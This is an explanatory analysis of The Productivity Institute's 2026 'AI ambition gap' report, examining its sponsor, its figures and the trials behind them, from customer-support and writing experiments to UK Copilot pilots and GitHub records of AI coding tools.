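# The Productivity Institute's finding that businesses invest in AI faster than it pays

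## The report, who paid for it and what it claims

*The AI Ambition Gap* is a report on artificial intelligence and productivity, the amount a firm or country produces for the work it puts in. The Productivity Institute, a UK research organisation, announced it on 29 October 2026. Its main finding is that businesses invest in AI far faster than they can turn it into productivity gains. The researchers call this shortfall the "AI ambition gap" and define it as the difference between what AI could do for a business and what the business gets from it in practice. The institute estimates that UK productivity could grow 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year faster if businesses closed the gap.

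The finding and figures below come from The Productivity Institute's announcement, *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, not from the full report.

### The institute and its sponsor

The Productivity Institute began work in September 2020 to find out why UK productivity has grown so slowly and what would raise it. It is based at Alliance Manchester Business School, part of the University of Manchester, and its partners include the universities of Cambridge, Glasgow, Sheffield and Warwick. The institute's *About Us* page describes its purpose as supplying evidence for government policy and business strategy.

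Most of the institute's money is public. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funding body, describes it on its *Productivity* page as a £32 million institute and the largest single investment the Economic and Social Research Council has ever made. King's College London, another partner, says £26 million came from the council and £6 million from the consortium led by the Manchester business school. That funding was for 60 months and would have ended in 2025, but the institute still names the council as its funder.

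Bytes Technology Group, a British company in the FTSE 250 share index, funded this report. Bytes's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes the company as a "value-added IT reseller" with nearly 6,000 customers in business and the public sector. It buys software from the makers and resells it at a margin. When a maker bills the customer directly, the maker pays Bytes a fee for advice and sales support. In the year to February 2026, Bytes billed customers £2.34 billion and made a gross profit of £167.3 million. It is one of Microsoft's largest UK partners by revenue and sells Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

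Bytes also sells services, which bring in about a fifth of its revenue and give it its most direct interest in the report's conclusion. The institute concludes that firms need better management, skills and organisational change before AI will pay. Bytes Technology Group expects AI to play "a significant role in our future growth", and has built teams for change management, security and skills because it believes adoption continues after the software is installed. A customer who accepted the institute's conclusion would have a reason to hire those teams.

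The company already held much the same view before the institute published. In its annual report, which its chair and chief executive signed off in May 2026, it cited a survey by the software firm Red Hat of 100 IT managers and directors in the UK. Their organisations planned to raise AI investment by an average of 32% in 2026, and 89% were not yet delivering value to customers from the AI they had. (The institute also has a figure of 89%, but for something else: the share of organisations that use AI somewhere in the business.)

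None of this makes the finding false. A reseller interested only in selling licences would be unlikely to pay for research showing that most firms have gained little from them. The sponsor's interest is easier to see in the framing. A firm that gets little from AI may be using a capable technology badly, in which case it should spend more on training and reorganisation. But the technology may also be worth less to the firm than the seller promised, and then it should spend less on AI. The word "ambition" favours the first explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence. So does the definition of the gap, because it depends on what AI "could do" for a business, which nobody can observe. Someone has to estimate it, and a higher estimate makes the gap wider.

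### How the researchers worked

The researchers reviewed existing studies on AI and productivity from around the world and interviewed experts from business, academia and government. They did not conduct a new survey of UK firms, though someone who read only the headline could easily think they had.

A review of this kind depends on the quality of its studies, and it has particular difficulty showing that gains shrink from one level to the next. The ideal test would follow the same firms throughout, timing tasks, then measuring the output of whole jobs and teams, then checking the accounts. A review has to combine results for different people in different places. The customer-support staff in one study did not work for the organisations that answered a survey about pilot projects, so the difference between the two results is partly due to differences between the groups. Interviews can help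 explain why gains disappear, since a manager may know exactly where work piles up, but they cannot establish how common the problem is.

A copy of the press release on a German financial news site is titled *Businesses are buying AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026), with "buying" where the institute has "investing". A subscription to an AI assistant is a purchase. Economists would also count paying staff to learn the tool and rebuild a process around it as investment, because the benefit lasts for years. The institute says firms do too little of that. "Buying" is therefore probably more exact, because firms have spent on the technology ahead of the training and reorganisation that would make it useful.

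### The argument, from task to economy

The Productivity Institute finds that AI makes individual tasks much quicker, but that the gains shrink from a task to a whole job, from a team to the organisation, and from the organisation to the wider economy.

AI helps with only some of the tasks in a job, so it saves a smaller share of the whole job than of those tasks. Suppose an employee with a 40-hour week uses AI for two hours, the top of the range the institute gives for most workers, and AI cuts the time for that work by 40%. Without AI, the work would have taken 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the employee saves 1 hour and 20 minutes, or about 3% of the week. Bytes describes a larger saving on a single task in its annual report. Its subsidiary Phoenix installed Copilot at West Yorkshire Fire and Rescue Service, where a manager had heard from staff that a report which used to take four weeks now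 takes a few hours. The value to the fire service as a whole depends on how often staff have to write such a report.

Bottlenecks limit how much of a team's gain reaches the organisation. Most work passes through several people, and if only one of them gets faster, work piles up at the next. In the institute's example, developers using AI coding tools write over three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. The institute recommends workflow redesign, which means changing the whole sequence of steps, checks and handovers in a process instead of speeding up one step. For software, that would mean finding a faster way to review and test code, or asking developers to write less but better code.

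*The new productivity paradox*, by the management consultancy McKinsey, makes a similar argument about the last step, from organisation to economy, in the UK. It gives three reasons why AI's potential does not appear in measured productivity. Most businesses have not adopted AI in an active or intentional way. Where they have, much of the potential is lost on the way from tasks and individuals to firms, markets and the economy. And AI often improves the quality of work more than it saves time, but official statistics capture quality improvements poorly. Another reason is that firms may use AI to win customers from each other. The winner's sales may rise a great deal, but the country gains only to the extent that the winner does the work more efficiently than the loser did.

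McKinsey's first reason seems to conflict with the institute's figure that nearly nine in ten organisations use AI. Both can be true, because the figure includes any company that uses AI "somewhere in the business", even if only a few people in marketing use a chatbot.

The institute groups two different effects under the heading "Where the gains leak away". Nothing was lost in the example of the 40-hour week, where a 40% gain became a 3% gain because AI touched only a small part of the job. In the software case, developers did produce extra code, but much of it never reached a user. Better management can recover that kind of loss. It can raise the 3% only by finding more tasks for AI to do, and whether those exist depends on the job and the technology at least as much as on the manager's ambition.

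Other firms have reached the same diagnosis. *UK firms are grappling with mismatched AI productivity gains*, an article in the technology publication ITPro, covers research by the consultancy Accenture, which found that only one in ten UK organisations had successfully deployed or scaled AI in their core operations. Accenture also advises redesigning systems and workflows. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because Accenture, McKinsey and Bytes all sell help with this sort of change, and reports of this kind often draw on the same few studies.

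### The main figures

The table has the figures from the institute's announcement, with the level each one describes and the kind of evidence behind it.

| Figure | Level | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolve 14% more queries an hour | Task | Workplace trial |
| Professionals finish writing and analysis tasks 40% faster, and to a higher standard | Task | Experiment |
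| Developers produce more than three times as much code and release 30% more software | Team | Software development records |
| Most workers use AI for no more than one to two hours a week | Job | Survey |
| 89% of organisations use AI somewhere in the business | Organisation | Survey |
| One in four has changed how work is done to make the most of AI | Organisation or team | Survey |
| 46% of organisations have got beyond pilot projects | Organisation | Survey |
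| 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI | Organisation | Survey |
| Of six countries, the UK has the largest share of workers in jobs that AI is most likely to help rather than replace | Economy | Analysis of the tasks in each occupation |
| Closing the gap could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth | Economy | Economic model |

The evidence is less direct for organisations than for single tasks, and least direct for the economy as a whole. For single tasks, researchers have counted queries and timed people at work. The figures for organisations come from surveys of managers and employees, and few firms can reliably work out what share of their profit comes from AI. For the economy, there is a projection that may not come true. The sentence in the announcement also leaves unclear whether "one in four" is a share of organisations or of workers.

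The table has no figure for spending. The headline compares how fast firms put money into AI with how fast the gains arrive, so supporting it would require data on both, ideally for the same firms over several years. Shallow use and few profits show that the gains are small so far, but not how much firms have spent to get them.

### Labour productivity, total factor productivity and percentage points

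Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labour productivity is output divided by the number of hours worked, or by the number of workers. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital (buildings, machines, software) do not explain. To find its growth, economists take the growth of output and subtract the growth of each input, weighted by that input's share of income:

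growth in TFP = growth in output − (labour's share × growth in hours) − (capital's share × growth in capital)

Suppose a firm produces £1,000,000 of value, after paying for its materials, in 20,000 hours of work. Its labour productivity is £50 an hour. The next year, with the same hours and prices, it produces £1,030,000, so its labour productivity rises 3% to £51.50 an hour. Over that year, the firm also increases its stock of computers, software and other equipment by 6%. If a third of income goes to capital, the extra equipment accounts for a third of 6%, or 2 of the 3 percentage points of growth. Since hours did not change, the remaining 1 point is growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

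A percentage point is the unit for a change in a rate. If the firm's labour productivity grows by 3.6% in the following year instead of 3%, its growth rate is 0.6 percentage points higher. It is also a fifth higher, and the two measures are easy to confuse.

The choice of measure matters for AI because spending on AI is partly spending on capital. A firm can raise its labour productivity by giving each employee more software, even if each pound of equipment yields no more than before. The institute gives its estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 points for "productivity", without specifying labour productivity or total factor productivity (TFP). A gain of that size would be a bigger achievement in TFP, because TFP growth excludes gains from simply buying more equipment.

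### Why a productivity gain may not pay

The title of the institute's report says businesses are unable to make AI "pay", but the finding is about productivity. Whether AI pays depends on profit, which can rise or fall independently of productivity.

Suppose an accountancy firm charges £1,000 to prepare a set of accounts. The work takes 20 hours at £40 an hour, which leaves a profit of £200. With AI the work takes 15 hours and costs £600, ignoring the price of the software, so for a while the firm makes £400 on each set. Then its competitors buy the same software and cut their prices to win clients, and the firm has to follow, until the price is £800 and the profit is back to £200. Its staff now prepare a third more accounts per hour than before, and statisticians who allow properly for the fall in price will record that as higher productivity. The owners are no better off, because the clients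 have received the whole gain.

Competition is only one way a firm can lose a gain. Its staff may win higher wages, or the software maker may raise its fee once customers depend on the software.

Profit can also change when productivity has not. In the year to February 2026, Bytes's operating profit fell by 5.6% although the amount it billed to customers rose by 11.5%. The directors attribute the fall partly to Microsoft cutting the incentives it pays to resellers. Such a cut lowers a reseller's profit however efficiently its staff work.

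This limits what anyone can conclude from the figure that only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from AI. The share would be low if AI did little for most firms, but also if it did a lot for them and competition had already passed the benefit on to their customers. A manager deciding whether to renew a contract may not care which explanation is right, since the money is gone either way. But the difference matters greatly for the growth of the whole economy, and only a measure of output per hour could distinguish the two.

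### The UK's record since 2008

Productivity growth in the UK slowed after the financial crisis of 2008, and economists, who have never fully explained the slowdown, call it the "productivity puzzle". The estimated slowdown shrank in autumn 2026, when the Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistics agency, changed how it measures hours worked. It had relied on answers to its Labour Force Survey, a method that increasingly overstated hours and so understated output per hour. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, describes the new measure, which combines several sources on the labour market. It shows output per hour growing by 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, compared with the old estimate of 0.7%. Taylor still considers the slowdown significant. Older estimates of its cost, such as UKRI's that the economy would be about £300 billion larger had productivity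 kept to its earlier trend, predate the change. Growth has been faster recently, with output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 2.5% higher than a year before. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, attribute this to a 2.0% rise in output and a 0.5% fall in hours worked. They put output per hour 8.8% above its 2019 level, or growth of about 1.2% a year. Du (2026), the institute's managing director, had warned in *The boom in the denominator* in August, before the new figures came out, that the revival then visible was mostly a fall in labour input. Du considered it undetermined whether UK firms had really become more productive.

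The new measure also makes the institute's estimate look smaller. Adding 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points to the old growth rate of 0.7% a year would have made growth 70% to 100% faster than in the decade after the crisis. With the new rate of 1.3%, the same addition would make growth roughly 40% to 55% faster. That would still be a large gain, and over ten years it would leave output per hour about 5% to 7% higher than otherwise.

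## Experiments and workplace trials on single tasks

The Productivity Institute says workers using AI resolved 14% more customer queries an hour and finished writing and analysis tasks 40% faster. It does not name the studies behind these figures, but the figures match two well-known papers by economists in the United States. Both are early studies whose participants used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, language models that OpenAI released in 2020 and 2022.

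### The customer-support study

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied the technical support desk of a large American software company. Owners of small businesses typed their questions into a chat window, and agents, most of them in the Philippines, spent about 40 minutes on each chat. The AI assistant ran on GPT-3, and its maker had trained it further on the company's own chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. During chats, it suggested replies and links to technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

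The company could not give everyone the assistant at once. Only two people ran the three-hour training sessions, and the budget was limited, so most of the rollout took place over the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. For months, some agents on a team had the assistant while their colleagues did not, and those colleagues are the comparison group. In a revision dated November 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe records of 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant. Their calculation amounts to this:

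chats resolved per hour = effect of the month + agent's usual level + effect of experience + β × access to AI + unexplained remainder

"Access to AI" is 1 once an agent has the assistant and 0 before, so β is the number of extra chats an hour due to the assistant. The other terms matter because managers decided who went first, and the agents who eventually got the assistant were already resolving 2.0 chats an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it. The estimated gain is 24% when the economists adjust only for the month and the office, but 15%, or 0.30 extra chats an hour, when they also adjust for differences between agents and for growing experience.

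The institute's 14% seems to come from the 2023 working paper, which covered 5,179 agents and reported a 34% gain for novice and low-skilled staff. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give 15% in the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. That change is too small to matter, and the differences between agents are much larger. In the 2024 revision, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change and a slight drop in quality. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

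During outages, agents who had used the assistant for several months kept some of the gain, still finishing chats faster than they had before they got it. This suggests that they had learned from its advice. The economists warn that these estimates are noisy because outages were rare.

Chats became only 8.5% shorter, and much of the rest of the gain came from agents handling more chats at once. The share of problems solved and the customers' ratings hardly changed on average, so the extra speed did not make the service worse.

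Answering chats is most of what these agents do, so this result covers nearly a whole job, though the institute uses it as an example of a faster task. The company also sends each new chat to whichever agent is available, so a minute saved on one customer goes to the next, which is unusual in office work.

In the study, only a pilot with about 50 agents was randomised, and the economists had no record of who was in its control group, so they had to compare the pilot's users with everyone else who lacked the assistant. Their data came from one company and did not show whether it later hired fewer agents or paid them differently.

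### The writing experiment

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, left much less to managers' choices. They recruited university-educated managers, marketers, grant writers, consultants, data analysts and human resources staff through an online survey platform. Each person did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a text editor, so that both groups had the same interruption. Three professionals from the writer's occupation graded each piece from 1 to 7 without knowing how it had been produced, and writers earned a bonus for better grades.

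On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes on average. In their revised version for journal publication, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang report that the ChatGPT group took 11 minutes (40%) less and that quality rose by 18%. In their earlier working paper, with 444 participants, the time fell by 10 minutes, or 37%. If these are the institute's sources, it has taken the older figure from one study and the newer figure from the other.

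The economists made a larger change to another figure. In the working paper, 68% of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer without editing. In the later version, that figure was 33%, and 53% said they had edited the answer. Most of those who edited were active for no more than two minutes after pasting in the text, and their grades were no higher than those for ChatGPT's raw output.

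The institute's phrase "writing and analysis" slightly overstates this result. The data analysts who took part wrote plans for an analysis but did not carry one out. Noy and Zhang point out that the tasks also didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. They had considered testing accuracy but decided that it would make the tasks artificial or take too much of the graders' time. They expected the gains in real jobs to be somewhat lower. When they followed up with participants two weeks later, about a third of those not using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

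### From a faster task to a freer week

Because an experiment like this one assigns the tool at random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the tool and not from more enthusiastic or capable people choosing to use it. But the experiment measures only the assigned task. Participants who finished in 16 minutes could use the 11 minutes they saved however they liked. An employer gains only if employees use that time productively, and loses some of it if a colleague has to check the text.

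The two figures are also in different units, which makes them look closer than they are. "14% more queries an hour" measures output per hour, while "40% faster" here means each piece took 40% less time, which is equivalent to writing 67% more pieces an hour (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). The gains in output per hour are therefore 14% for a real job and 67% for a short exercise.

The rule that turned a 40% saving into about 3% of a 40-hour week in the earlier example works for any task:

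share of the week freed = share of the week spent on the task × share of the task's time saved

If writing takes up 10% of a 40-hour week and AI cuts that time by 40%, four hours of writing become 2 hours and 24 minutes. That saves 1 hour and 36 minutes, or 4% of the week. If someone then spends half an hour checking the text, the saving falls to 1 hour and 6 minutes, or less than 3%. An employee who used the full 4% for more of the same mix of work would produce about 4.2% more. An employee who went home earlier instead would produce the same as before, and if the employer still recorded 40 hours, measured productivity would not change.

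If writing takes up 10% of the working week, even a tool that did all of it instantly and perfectly could free no more than that much time. For many office jobs, a manager would learn more from measuring how much of the week AI can help with than from another precise estimate of the time it saves on an email.

### Later trials in customer service and software

At least one later experiment in customer service found that an AI tool helped some groups of agents and hindered another, a difference that an average over all the agents would have hidden. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports on a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with separate results for five groups of support agents. In two of the groups, agents who used the tool replied about 12% to 13% faster. In another, they replied about 9% more slowly, and the share of customers who came back within ten minutes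 rose by 3.5 percentage points. The other two groups showed smaller changes.

The best-known contrary result is about programmers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, work at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked for five years on average on large software projects with public code. The developers listed 246 real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Then the equivalent of a coin toss decided, job by job, whether they could use it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude models of early 2025. The researchers measured:

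change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues found that jobs took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these are specific to this setting, in which developers work to high standards on a large body of code they know very well. The researchers do not conclude that AI slows developers down in general.

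Other trials in software point the other way. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 engineers at Google the same complex task and found that those with AI needed about 21% less time, again with a wide margin of error. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of the research, cites three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. That is a far bigger sample than METR's. However, counting finished tasks has a weakness that METR's design avoids, because a developer can split one job into three small ones without doing any more work. METR's developers defined each job before they knew whether they could use AI for it. (Large-scale records of developers' output raise the same problem.)

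METR has since tried to repeat its trial with newer tools. From August 2025 it paid 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, to do more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that with AI the returning developers needed 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. The researchers regard these estimates as unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

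Since the missing tasks are those where AI helps most, METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger than its estimates, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what programmers gain from AI at the end of 2026. The gap between what the developers believed and what the researchers measured is a more lasting finding, and it is a reason to distrust any self-reported figure for time saved.

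### Office assistants in the UK government

The largest UK trials rely on that kind of figure. They are especially relevant because they tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that the report's sponsor sells. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, the Government Digital Service (2025) reported on a trial in which 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies had Copilot for the last three months of 2024. The staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly 6% of a 7.5-hour day. More than four in five said they would not want to go back to working without it.

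The 26-minute figure comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered. Each picked a range for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts used the middle of each range and capped the largest saving at 60 minutes. Nobody timed the work, and there was no comparison group without Copilot. The Government Digital Service advises readers to consider the figure alongside other research on the value of such estimates.

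The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, studied its own staff more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to people it picked at random, and asked users to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for during one week. The analysts counted time as lost when someone threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because Copilot made it possible. They found small time savings on most kinds of task, with the largest on written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took some people longer than before.

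The department found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed a difference. This fits the institute's argument on a small scale, but it was not a strong test. Only 32% of licence holders returned a diary. The views of colleagues without Copilot came from a focus group of six, and the analysts watched just 11 people do tasks, five of them without the tool. The analysts could easily have missed a gain of 2% or 3% in a department's output.

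*An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026) covers a six-month trial with 3,549 staff. The department surveyed both users and a comparison group, and used statistical methods to compare them. The saving was 19 minutes a day (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*), and 73% of users said the quality of their work had improved. Most participants were head-office staff, so the time saving may not hold for people who deal with the public. The department acknowledged that it had not allocated licences at random, had relied on people's own reports, and had no measurements from before the trial (Technology Record, 2026, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*).

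Taken at face value, savings of 19 to 26 minutes a day are 4% to 6% of working time. That is about what the calculation for a writing task predicts, and far below 40%. I put more weight on the rough size of these savings than on the exact minutes, but nothing yet links them to better or cheaper public services.

### Whether newer models make these trials out of date

All the trials above with firm dates either used models from early 2025 or before, or had problems with newer ones. AI systems now take on whole projects, whereas GPT-3 could only offer the next reply in a chat. Readers could fairly object that the evidence describes a technology firms no longer use.

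Results on the Remote Labor Index support this objection, because they show progress that trials from 2023 could not have measured. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

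What such a score is worth to a firm depends on the cost of checking. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, and it takes two hours to find out whether the AI's version is good enough. If it is not, the professional starts again from nothing. The average time per project is then:

hours with AI = 2 + (share of AI versions that fail × 10)

At a success rate of 2.5%, the task takes an average of 11.75 hours with AI, so the firm would do better to spend the 10 hours it takes without it. At 21% the average is 9.9 hours, which saves almost nothing, and at 41.3% it is about 7.9 hours, a saving of 21%. AI saves time in this example only once its success rate passes 20%, the ratio of checking time to working time. A model can therefore improve a great deal before a firm gains anything, and the gain can then come quickly. The two hours allowed for checking are invented, however. In practice,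 people can often repair a failed attempt, which would raise the saving, while a faulty version that slips past the check would lower it.

Freelance projects also suit AI better than much in-house work does, because the client has to write down what a stranger needs to know. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the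 most important findings.

The work averaged 82%, but no task was up to standard, so somebody who knows the subject well enough to see what is missing still has to finish it. Giving that job to another copy of the model would be risky, because Epoch AI found that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans.

The objection is therefore right that task-level gains are probably larger now than in the trials the institute cites, and much larger for some work. It is weaker against the argument that a firm gains less overall than it does on single tasks. Neither of the new tests measures how much more a team produces with such a model, and the checking that Noy and Zhang left out of their experiment takes longer when the AI produces a whole project than when it drafts an email. Better models also raise what AI "could do" for a business, which is one side of the institute's gap,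 so the gap can widen even in a year when every firm gets more out of AI than it did the year before.

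## Software development records, from code written to software released

The Productivity Institute's software figures are the only ones it gives that follow the same kind of work from a single task to a finished product. According to these figures, AI coding tools more than triple the code developers write but raise software releases by only 30%. The institute does not name its source, but *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports the same 30%.

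The three economists used public records from GitHub, the main website where programmers store code and work on it together. They combined these with Microsoft's confidential records of who used its coding tool, GitHub Copilot. The data cover more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and early 2026.

GitHub records several stages of software development. A developer writes lines of code in files and saves a set of related changes as a "commit". When a piece of work is ready, the developer opens a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and add them to the project. From time to time, someone packages the project as a numbered version for people to use, called a "release".

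Demirer and colleagues compare three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot introduced in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. They take a written instruction, edit several files and run the code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents followed in May 2025 and work alone on a remote computer until they have a pull request ready for review.

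### How the comparison works

Nobody assigned these tools at random, and developers often try a new tool just when they are getting busy. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the tool with the busy spell. The economists therefore ran a matched event study. They paired each developer who started using a tool with one who never used it, who had opened a pull request on the matching date a year earlier, and who had made a similar number of commits in the 11 weeks before that. For each week after adoption they calculated:

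effect = (adopter's output ÷ adopter's earlier average) − (match's output ÷ match's earlier average)

If an adopter goes from four commits a week to nine, and the match goes from four to five, the effect is 2.25 − 1.25 = 1, or a 100% increase.

The matches come from a year earlier because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. Conditions on GitHub could have differed between the two years, but adopters and matches followed the same trend in the weeks before adoption. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

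The effect is an average of each person's percentage change, so somebody who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as somebody who goes from 100 to 200. This matters because the less active developers gained most. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter, who had averaged about 21 commits a week. A company that employs full-time programmers should probably expect a gain closer to 62%.

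### What "three times as much code" could mean

The table shows how much each measure rose with each kind of tool, and the economists' total for all three.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
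| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | no estimate | 1.3 times |

The totals are sums of the separate increases. For commits, the total increase is roughly 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with all three. The autocomplete figures come from developers who adopted it in 2022 and the others from developers who adopted agents in 2025, so the economists did not observe any one group making 2.8 times as many commits.

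The institute's "more than three times as much code" doesn't quite match any of the totals. Commits rose by 180%, to 2.8 times their original number, while files changed rose to 3.9 times and lines of code to 17.3 times. Lines of code are the most direct measure of the amount of code, since a commit can contain one line or a thousand and few people would call files changed an amount of code. The nearest match is for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose adopters made almost exactly three times as many commits and 29% more releases. The institute may also have rounded 2.8 up.

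The business news site Quartz compared a 741% increase in lines of code with a 20% increase in releases, and credited the result to "the latest AI coding tools". Both figures are in the paper, but they apply only to interactive agents. A 741% increase means 8.4 times as much code, so a reader who saw it reported both ways could think the figures came from different studies. Lines of code are also the weakest measure, because AI agents tend to write more lines than a job needs.

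Even the comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases is a little unfair to AI, because autonomous agents can make commits but cannot issue releases. Without the agents' work, the increase in commits is about 140%. The two figures also describe different groups, since the economists could calculate a percentage change in releases only for developers who had made at least one in the weeks before adoption. That left 2,800 of the Claude Code adopters, compared with 17,346 for commits.

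The economists' own check on Docker, a tool with no AI in it, is a bigger reason for caution. Docker packages software so that it runs the same way on any computer. Developers who adopted it went on to write 183% more lines of code, make 23% more commits and issue 12% more releases. Some of the gap between the increase in lines and the increase in releases therefore seems to occur whenever developers take up a new tool, perhaps because they do so when starting a large project.

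Docker may really make developers more productive, so Demirer and colleagues treat its effect as an upper limit on what such timing could explain. Subtracting it from the effect of interactive agents leaves 86% more commits but only about 8% more releases. The same subtraction eliminates the 10% rise in releases with autocomplete. The increase in releases was about 1% for Copilot's interactive agent and close to zero for OpenAI's Codex. It is fairly safe to conclude that releases rose much less than code, but the 30% figure is less certain.

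### Why a chain of work limits the gain

The economists explain the pattern with weak links, a formal version of the institute's bottleneck argument. When a product needs several steps and none can replace another, the slowest step limits the whole process.

How much the slow step matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another. If code became 1% cheaper relative to review, a firm minimizing its costs would use σ% more code per hour of review. If σ is 0, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions. If σ is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that comes after it.

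They put this into a CES production function, a formula for output in which σ stays constant. If AI multiplies the first input by A and the human input stays the same, then:

output after ÷ output before = [w × A^ρ + (1 − w)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here w is the weight of the AI-assisted input. With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. As an illustration, take equal weights, so that w is 0.5, and let AI multiply the first input by 2.8:

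- 2.8^(−3) = 0.046
- 0.5 × 0.046 + 0.5 = 0.523
- 0.523^(−1/3) = 1.24

Output rises by 24% when the AI tool multiplies the first step, writing code, by 2.8. If AI made that step infinitely fast, A^(−3) would fall to zero and output would be 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26 times its old level, so faster coding alone can never raise output by more than 26%. But if the firm also increases the human input by 20%, the gain goes from 24% to 47%. In this example, a modest increase in review raises output more than any further improvement in writing code.

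The economists estimate a weight of 0.75, not 0.5, which makes the loss at each step smaller. However, code goes through five steps from a written line to a release. Applying the formula five times with their values shows that an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if AI helped only with writing it. The 20% rise with interactive agents is above that limit, so if the model is right, these agents must also help with later steps, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

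The model is simple, and Demirer and colleagues offer its results as suggestive. They chose both values to fit the results for autocomplete, the oldest tool, and assumed both were the same at every step. The formula also keeps human work at each later step fixed, but developers who spend less time writing code could spend more time reviewing it. That would raise the gain, and it is the kind of change the institute means when it recommends workflow redesign.

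### Review queues inside companies

The GitHub study infers a bottleneck from how the gains shrink, but does not measure how long code waits for a reviewer. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) comes closer to measuring this, with records from 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering teams' work. The records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and include code, task lists and calendars. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

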